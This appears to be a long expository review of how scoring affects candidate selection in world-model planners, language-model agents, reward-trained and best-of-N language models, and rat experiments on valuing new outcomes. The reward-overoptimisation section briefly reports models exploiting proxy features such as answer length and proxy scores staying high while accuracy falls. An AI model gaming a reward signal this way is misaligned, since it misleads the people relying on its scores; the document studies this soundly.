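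After the full search on PointMaze, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a random final candidate in 76.9%. The score had most of its effect earlier in the search, when it moved the proposal distribution to a region where most plans work or, in some episodes, to one where none do. On Push-T, the share of candidates that succeeded rose from about one in a thousand in the first round to two in three in the last round of the full search. Only 14 of the 144 Push-T episodes still had both successful and failed plans among the final candidates, so the final choice could rarely affect success.

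The right-hand column therefore reflects the scoring as well as the proposals, since the score can steer the search away from a success before the last round. The split between unproposed and badly scored actions is clean for a planner that draws all its candidates before scoring any.

The planner executes the average of the elites without scoring it. With the small search, this average did better than the top-scored candidate on PointMaze (61.8% against 56.2%) and worse on Push-T (12.5% against 18.1%). Because it averages, the planner regularly executes a plan it never sampled, which qualifies the rule that a planner can't choose an action outside its candidate set. The executed plan is still a blend of plans that scored well.

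### How far the score is from the best choice

Counting successes treats a near miss like a wild one. To measure ranking more finely, Zhang and Li give each candidate $c$ in episode $i$ a true cost $J_i(c)$, which is its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success. A cost below 1 is a success. If $\hat{c}_i$ is the top-scored candidate, $J_i^*$ the lowest true cost in the set and $\bar{J}_i$ the average, then the *normalised regret* is

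$$\mathrm{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \left(J_i(\hat{c}_i) - J_i^*\right)}{\sum_i \left(\bar{J}_i - J_i^*\right)}.$$

Normalised regret is 0 if the score always ranks the best candidate first and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. Suppose an episode has three candidates with true costs of 0.5, 1.5 and 4. The average is 2, so a random pick's true cost is on average 1.5 higher than the best candidate's. If the score ranks the middle candidate first, the difference is 1, and the normalised regret is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

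For JEPA-WM with the small search, the normalised regret on PointMaze rose from 0.39 in the first round to 0.61 in the last. On Push-T it rose from 0.31 to 0.58, and on Wall it barely changed. Zhang and Li suggest that the final candidates are hard to rank because the same score has already selected them several times, so the remaining differences between them are those it detects least well.

Zhang and Li recomputed each candidate's score from a picture of the outcome it actually reached, to separate prediction errors from errors in the scoring rule. On PointMaze, the normalised regret in the last round dropped from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all the error came from the world model. On Push-T it dropped only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even with perfect predictions, closeness to the goal picture would be a poor guide to which of the final plans puts the block in the right place.

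On a fourth task, MetaWorld reach-wall, the score did not beat a random pick among the planner's final candidates. In this task, a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a point beyond a wall. The score ranked the first round of candidates well, with a normalised regret of 0.34, but the regret rose to 0.94 in the last round (95% interval 0.87 to 1.02). None of the planner's candidates reached the goal within a plan's 30 steps. Zhang and Li also used the score to rank movements from recorded robot data, where its normalised regret was 1.99, about twice that of a random pick. At least one recorded movement succeeded in 26% of episodes, but the score never ranked a successful one first. Using the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones improved these figures only slightly. This exception was found with one model and the small search, so it may not hold for the full search.

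Two attempts to improve the score did not raise the success rate. For PointMaze, Zhang and Li trained a network to estimate how many video frames separate an outcome from the goal. On a fixed set of candidates, the new score cut the regret of the top choice from 2.64 to 1.33, but it led to fewer successes inside the planner. The original planner succeeded in 33 of 48 episodes, compared with 28 when the new score chose among the original planner's candidates and 21 when it guided the whole search.

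In 28 episodes across those two uses, the original planner succeeded but the new score led to failure. In 25 of them, the plan that the new score preferred ended closer to the goal when the ball's velocity was counted along with its position, but no closer in position alone. The success test counts only position, so the new score was giving weight to a difference that the test does not measure.

The other attempt was on Push-T, under a stricter test that required the block to cover 95% of the target area. With the new score, the planner chose plans that covered somewhat more of the target, but it succeeded in 0 of 48 episodes, the same as without the new score. In the 48 training episodes, none of the 64 candidates succeeded when executed, so no score could have led the planner to a success there.

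### Wider search and replanning

Wider search helped in these experiments, although errors in the score are a reason to expect it to do harm. With a single plan per episode and the same score, going from the small to the full search raised JEPA-WM's success rate from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall and from 61.8% to 77.1% on PointMaze. The score's errors were evidently too small, or too rare among the plans the search reached, to cancel the benefit of better candidates.

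In the replanning condition, the planner executed the first five steps of its plan, took a new picture and searched again, six times per episode. Success with the small search rose from 61.8% to 89.6% on PointMaze and from 12.5% to 36.1% on Push-T. But the planner also scored 1,920 plans instead of 320, so the gain could come from the extra search as well as from the new pictures.

On PointMaze, the extra search can't explain replanning's advantage. Replanning succeeded in 89.6% of episodes with 1,920 candidates, while a single plan from the full search of 9,000 candidates succeeded in 77.1%. On Push-T, Zhang and Li also tested a planner that used all 1,920 candidates for one plan. It succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning, so they found no benefit from the new observations at this level of search.

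The difference fits the sources of error in the two tasks. On PointMaze, a new picture shows where the ball is, which corrects the world model's mistakes. On Push-T, most of the ranking error comes from the distance between pictures, and the planner uses the same distance each time it replans.

Replanning can also hide how badly a score ranks candidate plans. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM succeeded in about 90% of episodes with either the small or the full search when it could replan. Without replanning, the top-scored candidate from the small search failed in 49 of the 130 cases where a successful candidate was available, and the top-scored candidate from the full search did no better than a random one. Zhang and Li therefore recommend reporting ranking quality and the success rate without replanning alongside the usual success rate.

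### Decisions where all candidates succeed or all fail

A planner can gain from better ranking only if its candidates lead to different results. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with Cosmos Policy, which controls a robot in a simulated kitchen. Cosmos Policy is a *world action model*, a network that generates a sequence of movements together with a picture of the result. At each of 48 decisions, the researchers drew 16 candidates. For each one, they restored the simulator, executed the candidate's first 16 movements and let the same policy finish the task.

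At 32 of the 48 decisions all the candidates led to success, and at 10 they all led to failure. Only 6 had mixed results. A random pick succeeded 68.9% of the time, and a perfect one would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. If $q_t$ is the share of successful candidates at decision $t$, the most that ranking can add to a random pick over $N$ decisions is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in \text{mixed}} (1 - q_t).$$

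At the six mixed decisions, 17.7% of the candidates succeeded on average, so $H = \frac{6}{48} \times 0.823$, or 10.3 percentage points.

Choosing candidates by the model's own value estimate achieved none of the possible 10.3-point gain. It selected a successful candidate at the 32 decisions where every candidate succeeded, but at none of the six where only some did. Using a separate vision-language model to score progress from the pictures gave the same result. Random picks would have succeeded at only about one of those six decisions, so the result doesn't show that either score is worse than chance. The six decisions also come from only three runs of the robot. Leaving out the run in which the robot had to turn off a stove reduces the possible gain to 4.0 points.

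Yuan and colleagues then took 64 new decisions from different stages of the same four tasks and had the robot execute all 32 predicted movements before it planned again. This time every candidate succeeded in 25 decisions, every candidate failed in 26, and the results were mixed in 13. Picking at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, picking by the value estimate 51.6%, and always picking the best candidate 59.4%. The value estimate's small advantage over random picking nearly disappears if ties are broken at random instead of by taking the first candidate in the list.

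Choosing more varied movements did not make it more likely that at least one would succeed, since two quite different arm movements can both miss the handle. From 32 stored candidates at each of the original 48 decisions, the researchers selected four whose movements were as far apart as possible. This increased the average distance between movements by 36% compared with the first four candidates, but the share of decisions with at least one success stayed at 72.9%.

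Repeating a whole task helped more, but only in some scenes. Across 720 kitchen scenes, the policy succeeded on the first try in 64.3% and at least once in 16 tries in 77.4%. It failed all 16 tries in the other 163 scenes. If each try had an independent 64.3% chance of success in every scene, the policy would have succeeded at least once in practically every scene. In scenes like the 163 failures, drawing more samples from the same proposal distribution would help slowly, if at all.

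### Candidates proposed by language models

Agents built on language models write their candidate actions in words, and they often leave out the one they need. In *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent working in Word, Excel or PowerPoint proposed five actions at each step. A world model predicted the next screenshot for each action, and the agent then chose one of the five. The researchers tested the agent on 339 steps from recorded tasks and counted a choice as correct if it matched the recorded action.

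They report that about 35% of the candidate sets lacked the recorded action. Their counts for the four language models they tried range from 34% to 47%. With GPT-4o as the agent, the recorded action was missing in 127 cases. In the other 212, the agent chose it about 160 times and chose another action about 52 times. The agent would have scored only 63% even if it had always chosen correctly among its proposals. Adding the world model raised its score from 45.6% to 47.2%.

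These figures probably overstate how often the agent had no good option, because another action may work as well as the recorded one. For example, an agent can make text bold from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger ones may leave out fewer useful actions.

Guan and colleagues also found that more information about the outcomes could make agents' choices worse. When the agents received a written description of each predicted change along with the predicted screenshot, all four scored lower than with the screenshot alone, and two scored lower than with no world model. One explanation they suggest is that the description and the screenshot sometimes contradict each other.

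Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, divide the loss from a single decision into similar parts. Their agent plays text-based household and science tasks. It proposes up to eight actions, predicts what each would lead to, gives each a cost from 0 to 100, and turns the costs into weights that favour cheap actions. A final language model, the controller, sees all of this and decides. If $\bar{C}$ is the true cost, $a$ the action taken and $a^\circ$ the best action there is, whether proposed or not, they prove that

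$$E[\bar{C}(a)] - \bar{C}(a^\circ) \le \delta + \Delta + 2\epsilon + \lambda \ln N.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much worse the best candidate is than $a^\circ$, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated costs, and $\delta$ is how much worse the controller's choice is than the weighted average of the candidates. The last term arises because the weights spread over all $N$ candidates instead of resting on the lowest-cost candidate, and $\lambda$ sets how much they spread. At $\lambda = 10$ and $N = 8$, that term alone is about 21 points out of 100, so the bound is better for identifying sources of loss than for predicting its size.

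On a single try, the agent solved 60.4% of the 134 household tasks with one candidate per step, 65.7% with eight and 64.2% with sixteen. On the 90 science tasks, it solved 43.3%, 46.7% and 42.2%. These differences amount to a few tasks and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that sixteen candidates are better than eight for a single try.

Unlike the weights, the controller can take actions outside the candidate set. Lu and colleagues found that it did so in 1.6% to 6.0% of decisions.

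### What resettable simulations can and cannot show

In the example of the three levers, the agent's record wasn't enough to settle the question, but in a simulator researchers can try every lever from the same starting point. Restoring that point exactly can be difficult even in software. Yuan's team repeated one full continuation four times and got the same result each time, but they couldn't certify that all of their restored states were complete.

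Such tests are seldom possible outside a simulator. Zhang and Li left real robots out of their study because every candidate has to start from the same state. Guan and colleagues make a similar point about office software, where undoing an action doesn't always work and a single mistake can damage a document, so they compared the agent's choices with a recorded action instead of carrying out all five candidates.

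Whether an agent can undo its errors also affects the results for replanning. In PointMaze, a ball that rolls the wrong way can roll back, so an agent that notices the error soon enough can correct it. An agent that has overwritten the only copy of a spreadsheet may see the mistake in a new screenshot but have no way to correct it.

These experiments also measure success by the goal alone. In Zhang and Li's tasks, a plan succeeds if the ball, block or gripper is close enough to its target at the last step, whatever happened on the way. The tests therefore measure how often a planner misses a plan that reaches the goal, but not how often it does damage that neither its score nor the success test counts. The delivery robot would pass such a test even if it drove across the flower bed to reach its destination.

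## Experiments on language models trained or selected by reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, so it can serve as a proposal distribution. A designer can use a score to train the model to give high-scoring answers more often, or can leave the model unchanged and pick the highest-scoring of several answers. Either way, the score directly affects only the answers that the model produces.

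### One update over four answers

Suppose a language model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and has four ways of answering. It can add them one by one correctly, add them one by one and make a mistake, guess 5,000, or group them into fifty pairs that each add up to 101. Adding correctly and pairing both give the right sum, 5,050.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common training method, draws a group of answers to the same question and gives each a reward $r_i$, here 1 if the sum is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

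$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}.$$

This *advantage* takes the place of the reward in the REINFORCE update described earlier. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Say the group contains two slips, one correct addition and one guess. The correct addition has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the model stores a separate number for each answer, one update with a step size of 1 gives:

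| Answer | Times drawn | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one by one and slips | 2 | 50% | 37.0% |
| Adds one by one correctly | 1 | 30% | 45.7% |
| Guesses 5,000 | 1 | 19% | 16.3% |
| Groups into pairs | 0 | 1% | 0.99% |

The model didn't draw the pairing method, so the update contains no reward for it. Its probability changes only because the four probabilities have to add up to 100%. With a different group of draws it might have risen slightly, but any other undrawn answer, right or wrong, would have risen in the same proportion.

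If all the answers in the group are wrong, the model doesn't change. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets all 16 answers in a group wrong about 98% of the time, so it learns least from the hardest problems.

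A real network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so changing them to favour one answer also affects others. Suppose strengthening the correct addition moves the pairing method half as far in the same direction, because both begin by writing out the numbers. The pairing method then rises from 1% to 1.2%, although nobody has scored it. But a wrong answer that begins the same way could gain just as much.

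### Whether training adds abilities

Training a language model with reward clearly makes some correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Averaged over many problems, it is the candidate coverage of $k$ draws. To estimate it, they drew $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the chance that $k$ of those $n$ include a correct one:

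$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers among 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 53%.

They compared models before and after training with rewards that a program can check. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers) and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The problems ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the American competition AIME. They also tested models that write programs and one that answers questions about pictures.

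The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, as researchers call the models before this training, caught up and overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of harder mathematical problems, the 32-billion base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. In a separate training run of the 7-billion model, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

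| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model's average success rate can rise even as it becomes much less likely to solve some problems. Suppose training raises its chance of solving one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers its chance on another from 2% to 0.01%. The average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%, because 256 attempts almost always solved the second problem before training and hardly ever do afterward.

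The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, all among the 23 that its base model solved. Yue's team also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. They concluded that the training brings out abilities the base model already has. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model outperformed its base model at every $k$.

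Whether a base model already has an answer is a matter of degree. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every finite answer some positive probability, so in principle the base model can produce any of them. In practice, many correct answers are so improbable that no practical number of draws would include them. For users, training that raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in ten is effectively the same as adding a new answer, even though the base model could already produce it.

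### Longer training

Other researchers suspected that the training had been too short. In 2025, a group at the chip maker NVIDIA claimed that prolonged training, using a method they called ProRL, extends what a model can solve. The technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The run took about 16,000 hours of processor time and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model from settling too early on a narrow set of answers, the researchers sampled answers at a high temperature and penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer one. They also skipped questions that the model always or never answered correctly, since these give no learning signal. Success on the first attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points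 on logic puzzles.

A model's first attempt at each question can't settle the dispute, so Wu's team, which included four of ProRL's authors, gave the ProRL models and their base model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793.

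Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that succeeds on average once in 8,192 attempts will fail in all 8,192 attempts 37% of the time. But if the two models were equally good on each question, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses outnumbered the gains by more than three to one.

On some puzzles, the trained model did much better on the first attempt but lost its lead when both models had many attempts. On a hard task about colouring the nodes of a network, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On a task about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead at the largest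 number of attempts, so longer training does seem to have enabled it to solve some new problems.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training first narrows a model's range and later widens it. Wu and colleagues found the reverse order on two of six problem sets in a shorter, 300-step run. Compared with before training, the model could solve more of those problems partway through the run but fewer by the end. That run may have been too short to reach the proposed second stage. *BroRL* (2025) suggests drawing more answers per question instead of only training for longer. If one in a thousand answers is correct on average, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including a correct answer, and a group of 500 has a 39% chance.

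### New procedures from familiar steps

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial language in which researchers can check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network on chains of single replacements, such as "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". The network then had to reduce long words to a single letter within 256 tokens. The reward was 1 if the format and the final letter were right, and 0 otherwise.

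In the harder problems, making one replacement at a time takes too many tokens. Before reward training, the network solved none of the 32 problems at the two highest difficulty levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems with 16 attempts, even though its training included no problems from those levels. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a".

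This result is consistent with the limit on sampled answers, because the network never had to draw a complete solution to a hard problem by luck. In 60% of the training problems, single replacements fitted within the limit, so the network could earn rewards from the start. If it happened to combine two steps correctly on one of these problems, training could strengthen that shortcut, and the network could then use it on harder problems.

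The researchers also tried *rejection fine-tuning*, which keeps the successful answers and trains the network to imitate them. The network improved faster at first but then levelled off, partly because it also copied invalid steps that happened to occur in successful answers. GRPO learns from failures as well. If a step appears in $k^+$ of the $n$ successes and $k^-$ of the $G-n$ failures in a group of $G$ answers, then GRPO pushes its frequency in the direction of

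$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

The reward doesn't depend on whether each step is valid, so an invalid step doesn't lower the reward of an answer that ends in the right letter. Training still discourages invalid steps because they occur more often in failures. For example, if an invalid step appears in one of 4 successes and 6 of 12 failures, the difference between the two rates is $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$, so the step becomes rarer.

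Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. The model also applied its shortcuts to a type of circuit rule that its training had never required. The four-answer example leaves out this kind of generalization.

Other results from 2026 support the view that training mostly brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were too easy to reveal a new ability. The study also reports that sustained training improves reasoning modestly, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

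*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested how many of a base model's token choices must change to reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the answers, but the researchers substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Exaggerating the base model's existing preferences did not consistently produce the gain on AIME problems. Training therefore seems to change a small share of the model's token choices, rather than only making it more confident in the ones it already preferred.

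Cai and colleagues instead used a teacher model to supply the missing answers. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten slightly too hard for it, trained the model on the teacher's solutions, and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The comparison suggests that the models could make use of better answers once they had seen some, although part of the new ability came from the teacher.

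### Choosing the best of N answers

In *best-of-N selection*, a reward model picks one of $N$ answers sampled from a language model. This doesn't change the language model, so $N$ alone determines how much of the model's distribution of answers the selection can reach.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, and 0.1% are wrong answers that the reward model rates above every right one. The reward model rates all other wrong answers below the right ones.

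| Answers drawn | At least one is right | The selected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 36.8% |

Up to 50 draws, selection improves because each draw makes it more likely that a right answer is among the candidates. After that, further draws barely raise this chance and mainly raise the chance of including a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly.

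Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how coverage and scoring errors combine. They measure how well a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers the answers of a better policy $\pi^*$ by

$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where a high $C$ means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular answer, and the base model gives that answer 1% of the time, then $C = 100$. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of selection there are cases in which it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\epsilon^2}$. With $C = 100$ and $\epsilon^2 = 0.01$, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale where a right answer might be worth 1.

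The two quantities multiply because the reward model's average error is a poor measure of its error on rare answers. Misjudging an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time by a full point adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. So a reward model can look accurate on typical answers and still be useless for judging the rare good one.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can do as well as any method if coverage is good in a strict sense and $N$ is well chosen, but gets worse once $N$ passes a threshold. On GSM8K, with several base models and a public reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers stayed high. Their alternative penalizes large increases in an answer's probability relative to the base model, though a designer still has to set the strength of the penalty. Its behaviour changes little after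 a certain number of draws, and its accuracy did not fall in the experiments.

### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers had measured this decline several years earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found it both when a reward model selects answers and when it trains the language model. Since human ratings are expensive, experiments of this kind typically use a "gold" reward model in place of people and optimize a "proxy" that imitates it. For training, the gold score follows a curve of the form

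$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, quality peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and is back at its starting level by $d \approx 7.4$. The curve gives precise form to the earlier calculation in which the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

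Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. The trained models tended to exploit simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

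*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, so a designer can weigh collecting more comparisons against optimizing less. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held for both best-of-N and a softer reweighting of answers. But the gold score is itself a model's output, so none of these curves measures what happens to qualities that people care about but the gold model misses.

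### Scoring unfinished answers

Best-of-N scores only complete answers, so it fails on tasks where the model almost never samples a good one. Suppose a model writes strings of 100 letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and we want a string without any c. Only about one string in $4 \times 10^{17}$ qualifies. A *process verifier*, which scores unfinished answers, can reject each c as soon as it appears, so that only that letter has to be redrawn. Scoring then helps to produce a candidate that random sampling would almost never find.

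*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how small errors in such a verifier can build up. Suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by 20%. The program then picks *a* 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. After 100 letters, the string of all *a*'s is about 6,000 times as likely as it should be.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy lets the program delete its last step. At each point, the program either adds a step or deletes the last one, choosing each move with probability proportional to its weight. The weight of adding a step is the model's probability for that step times $\hat{V}$ of the longer text, where $\hat{V}$ is the verifier's estimate for a beginning. The weight of deleting the last step is $\hat{V}$ of the current text. If $\hat{V}$ is too high for some beginning, the program is too likely to move to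 it, but also more likely to step back from it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the verifier's errors stay within a fixed factor and the program can check finished answers exactly, it produces finished answers with almost exactly the right probabilities. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, and the program may have to repeat the process before it ends on a complete answer.

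In tests with a small network that completed strings of brackets, no tested setting of two standard methods was both more accurate and more varied than backtracking, given about as many queries to the network. When a language model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking brought the distribution of lengths closer to the target but made no clear difference to the types of data in the tests. In most of the experiments, backtracking needed more computation than simpler methods.

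An early scoring error can keep the program from proposing good answers, as it can with planners that search in rounds. If the program backtracks, it may still propose them.

The two kinds of failure are easier to separate with complete answers, and they call for different remedies. Before training, a perfect scorer would not have helped on the 32 hardest word problems, because none of the 1,024 attempts at each was right. The network had to produce different proposals, which it did after learning shortcuts on easier problems. In the GSM8K experiment, drawing more answers could only increase the chance that a right one was available, yet beyond a certain $N$ the selected answers got worse. The remedy there is a better reward model or a weaker search, because more proposals give the scorer more chances to select a wrong answer.

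## Experiments on animals: valuing an outcome never enjoyed before

A learned reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. An animal has a similar problem when its body changes, because a food that was bad for it yesterday may be what it needs today. If the animal scored foods only by past reward, it would have to taste the food again before wanting it. Experiments on rats suggest that some of their behaviour is limited in this way, but not all of it.

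### A lever that signalled salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested 12 rats with a brine about three times as salty as seawater. Rats usually refuse to drink this, so the researchers squirted it into their mouths through an implanted tube. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signalled sugar water, and a third signalled that no squirt would follow. The rats got the same squirts whatever they did.

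After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The researchers chose salt because laboratory rats get plenty in their food and almost never run short, so the appetite would be new to them.

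The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid, so the rats couldn't find out that the brine now tasted good. They went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever much as before and still ignored the third, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. Most of them also made the licking movements that rats make in response to pleasant tastes.

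When Robinson and Berridge gave the rats the brine again later that day, they made about 40 times as many of these movements as on any previous day. Once the rats' salt balance had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the strong brine since the test day.

In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, Fos rose far more in salt-deprived rats that saw the salt lever than in those that did not. This suggests that the brain combined the cue with the bodily need.

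The sample was small, but nearly every rat changed its behaviour in the same way. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive. A more important limitation for the question of planning is that nibbling the lever had never produced salt. The rats gave a new value to a signal of salt, but they didn't have to choose an action to get salt.

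### Rats that had to taste the drink first

When rats do have to choose an action, they often fail to take a new need into account. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) describe experiments from the late 1980s by Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for a sugar solution and the other for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without giving either reward. Only the solution relieves thirst, so a rat that worked out the consequences should have favoured the action that had earned it. The rats did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, learning what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that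 state.

Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when thirst decreased. They let 32 rats try a flavoured drink, half of them while thirsty and half while they had free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. In the test, which again gave no reward, half were thirsty and half had free access to water. The table shows how often they pressed, as a percentage of their presses in the last training session:

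| State when they first tried the drink | Tested thirsty | Tested with free access to water |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Free access to water | 66% | 40% |

Rats that had tried the drink only while thirsty kept pressing even when they had all the water they wanted. The 107% isn't reliably higher than the percentages for the thirsty groups, but the 40% is reliably lower than the other three taken together.

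In another experiment, 36 rats each tried one drink while thirsty and a different one while they had free access to water, then learned a separate action to earn each drink. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tried with free access to water. A general dislike of the cage can't explain the difference between the two actions, because the rats had received both drinks in the same cage.

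It is hard to be sure that an animal has never had a relevant experience. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) reports that another laboratory repeated the hunger-to-thirst test with a weaker sugar solution and found that rats favoured it without having tried it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with a weak solution, and suggested that it tasted much like water, which the rats had been drinking when thirsty all their lives.

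Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the neuroscience of motivation, points out that the salt result might have a similar explanation. The rats may sometimes have eaten slightly salty food when they were slightly short of salt, and learned that salt is good at such times. He thinks this is less likely than an innate response, but Robinson and Berridge's experiment doesn't rule it out.

### The lever and the food flap

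The rats in these lever experiments often had to push open a flap to reach the food after pressing the lever. Balleine noticed in 1992 that a change in hunger after training affected the two actions differently. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Neither group had tried the food at its new level of hunger.

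Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review the follow-up work. When researchers removed the flap, lever pressing itself responded at once to a change in hunger. In another experiment without a flap, rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get a pellet. After eating their fill of ordinary food, they did less of the second action, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the pellets while full.

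Balleine and colleagues then tested whether illness has the same effect. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order and rewarded them with sugar solution in a single session. Immediately afterwards, half the rats got an injection that made them ill. The others got it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. In a test without reward the next day, the first group did less of the second action than the other group but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Only the rats that tasted it again did less of the first action.

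These results also help to explain a disagreement with the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who had found that rats pressed a lever or pulled a chain less often even when they had not retasted the food. His apparatus had no flap, so his rats' actions were closer to the reward.

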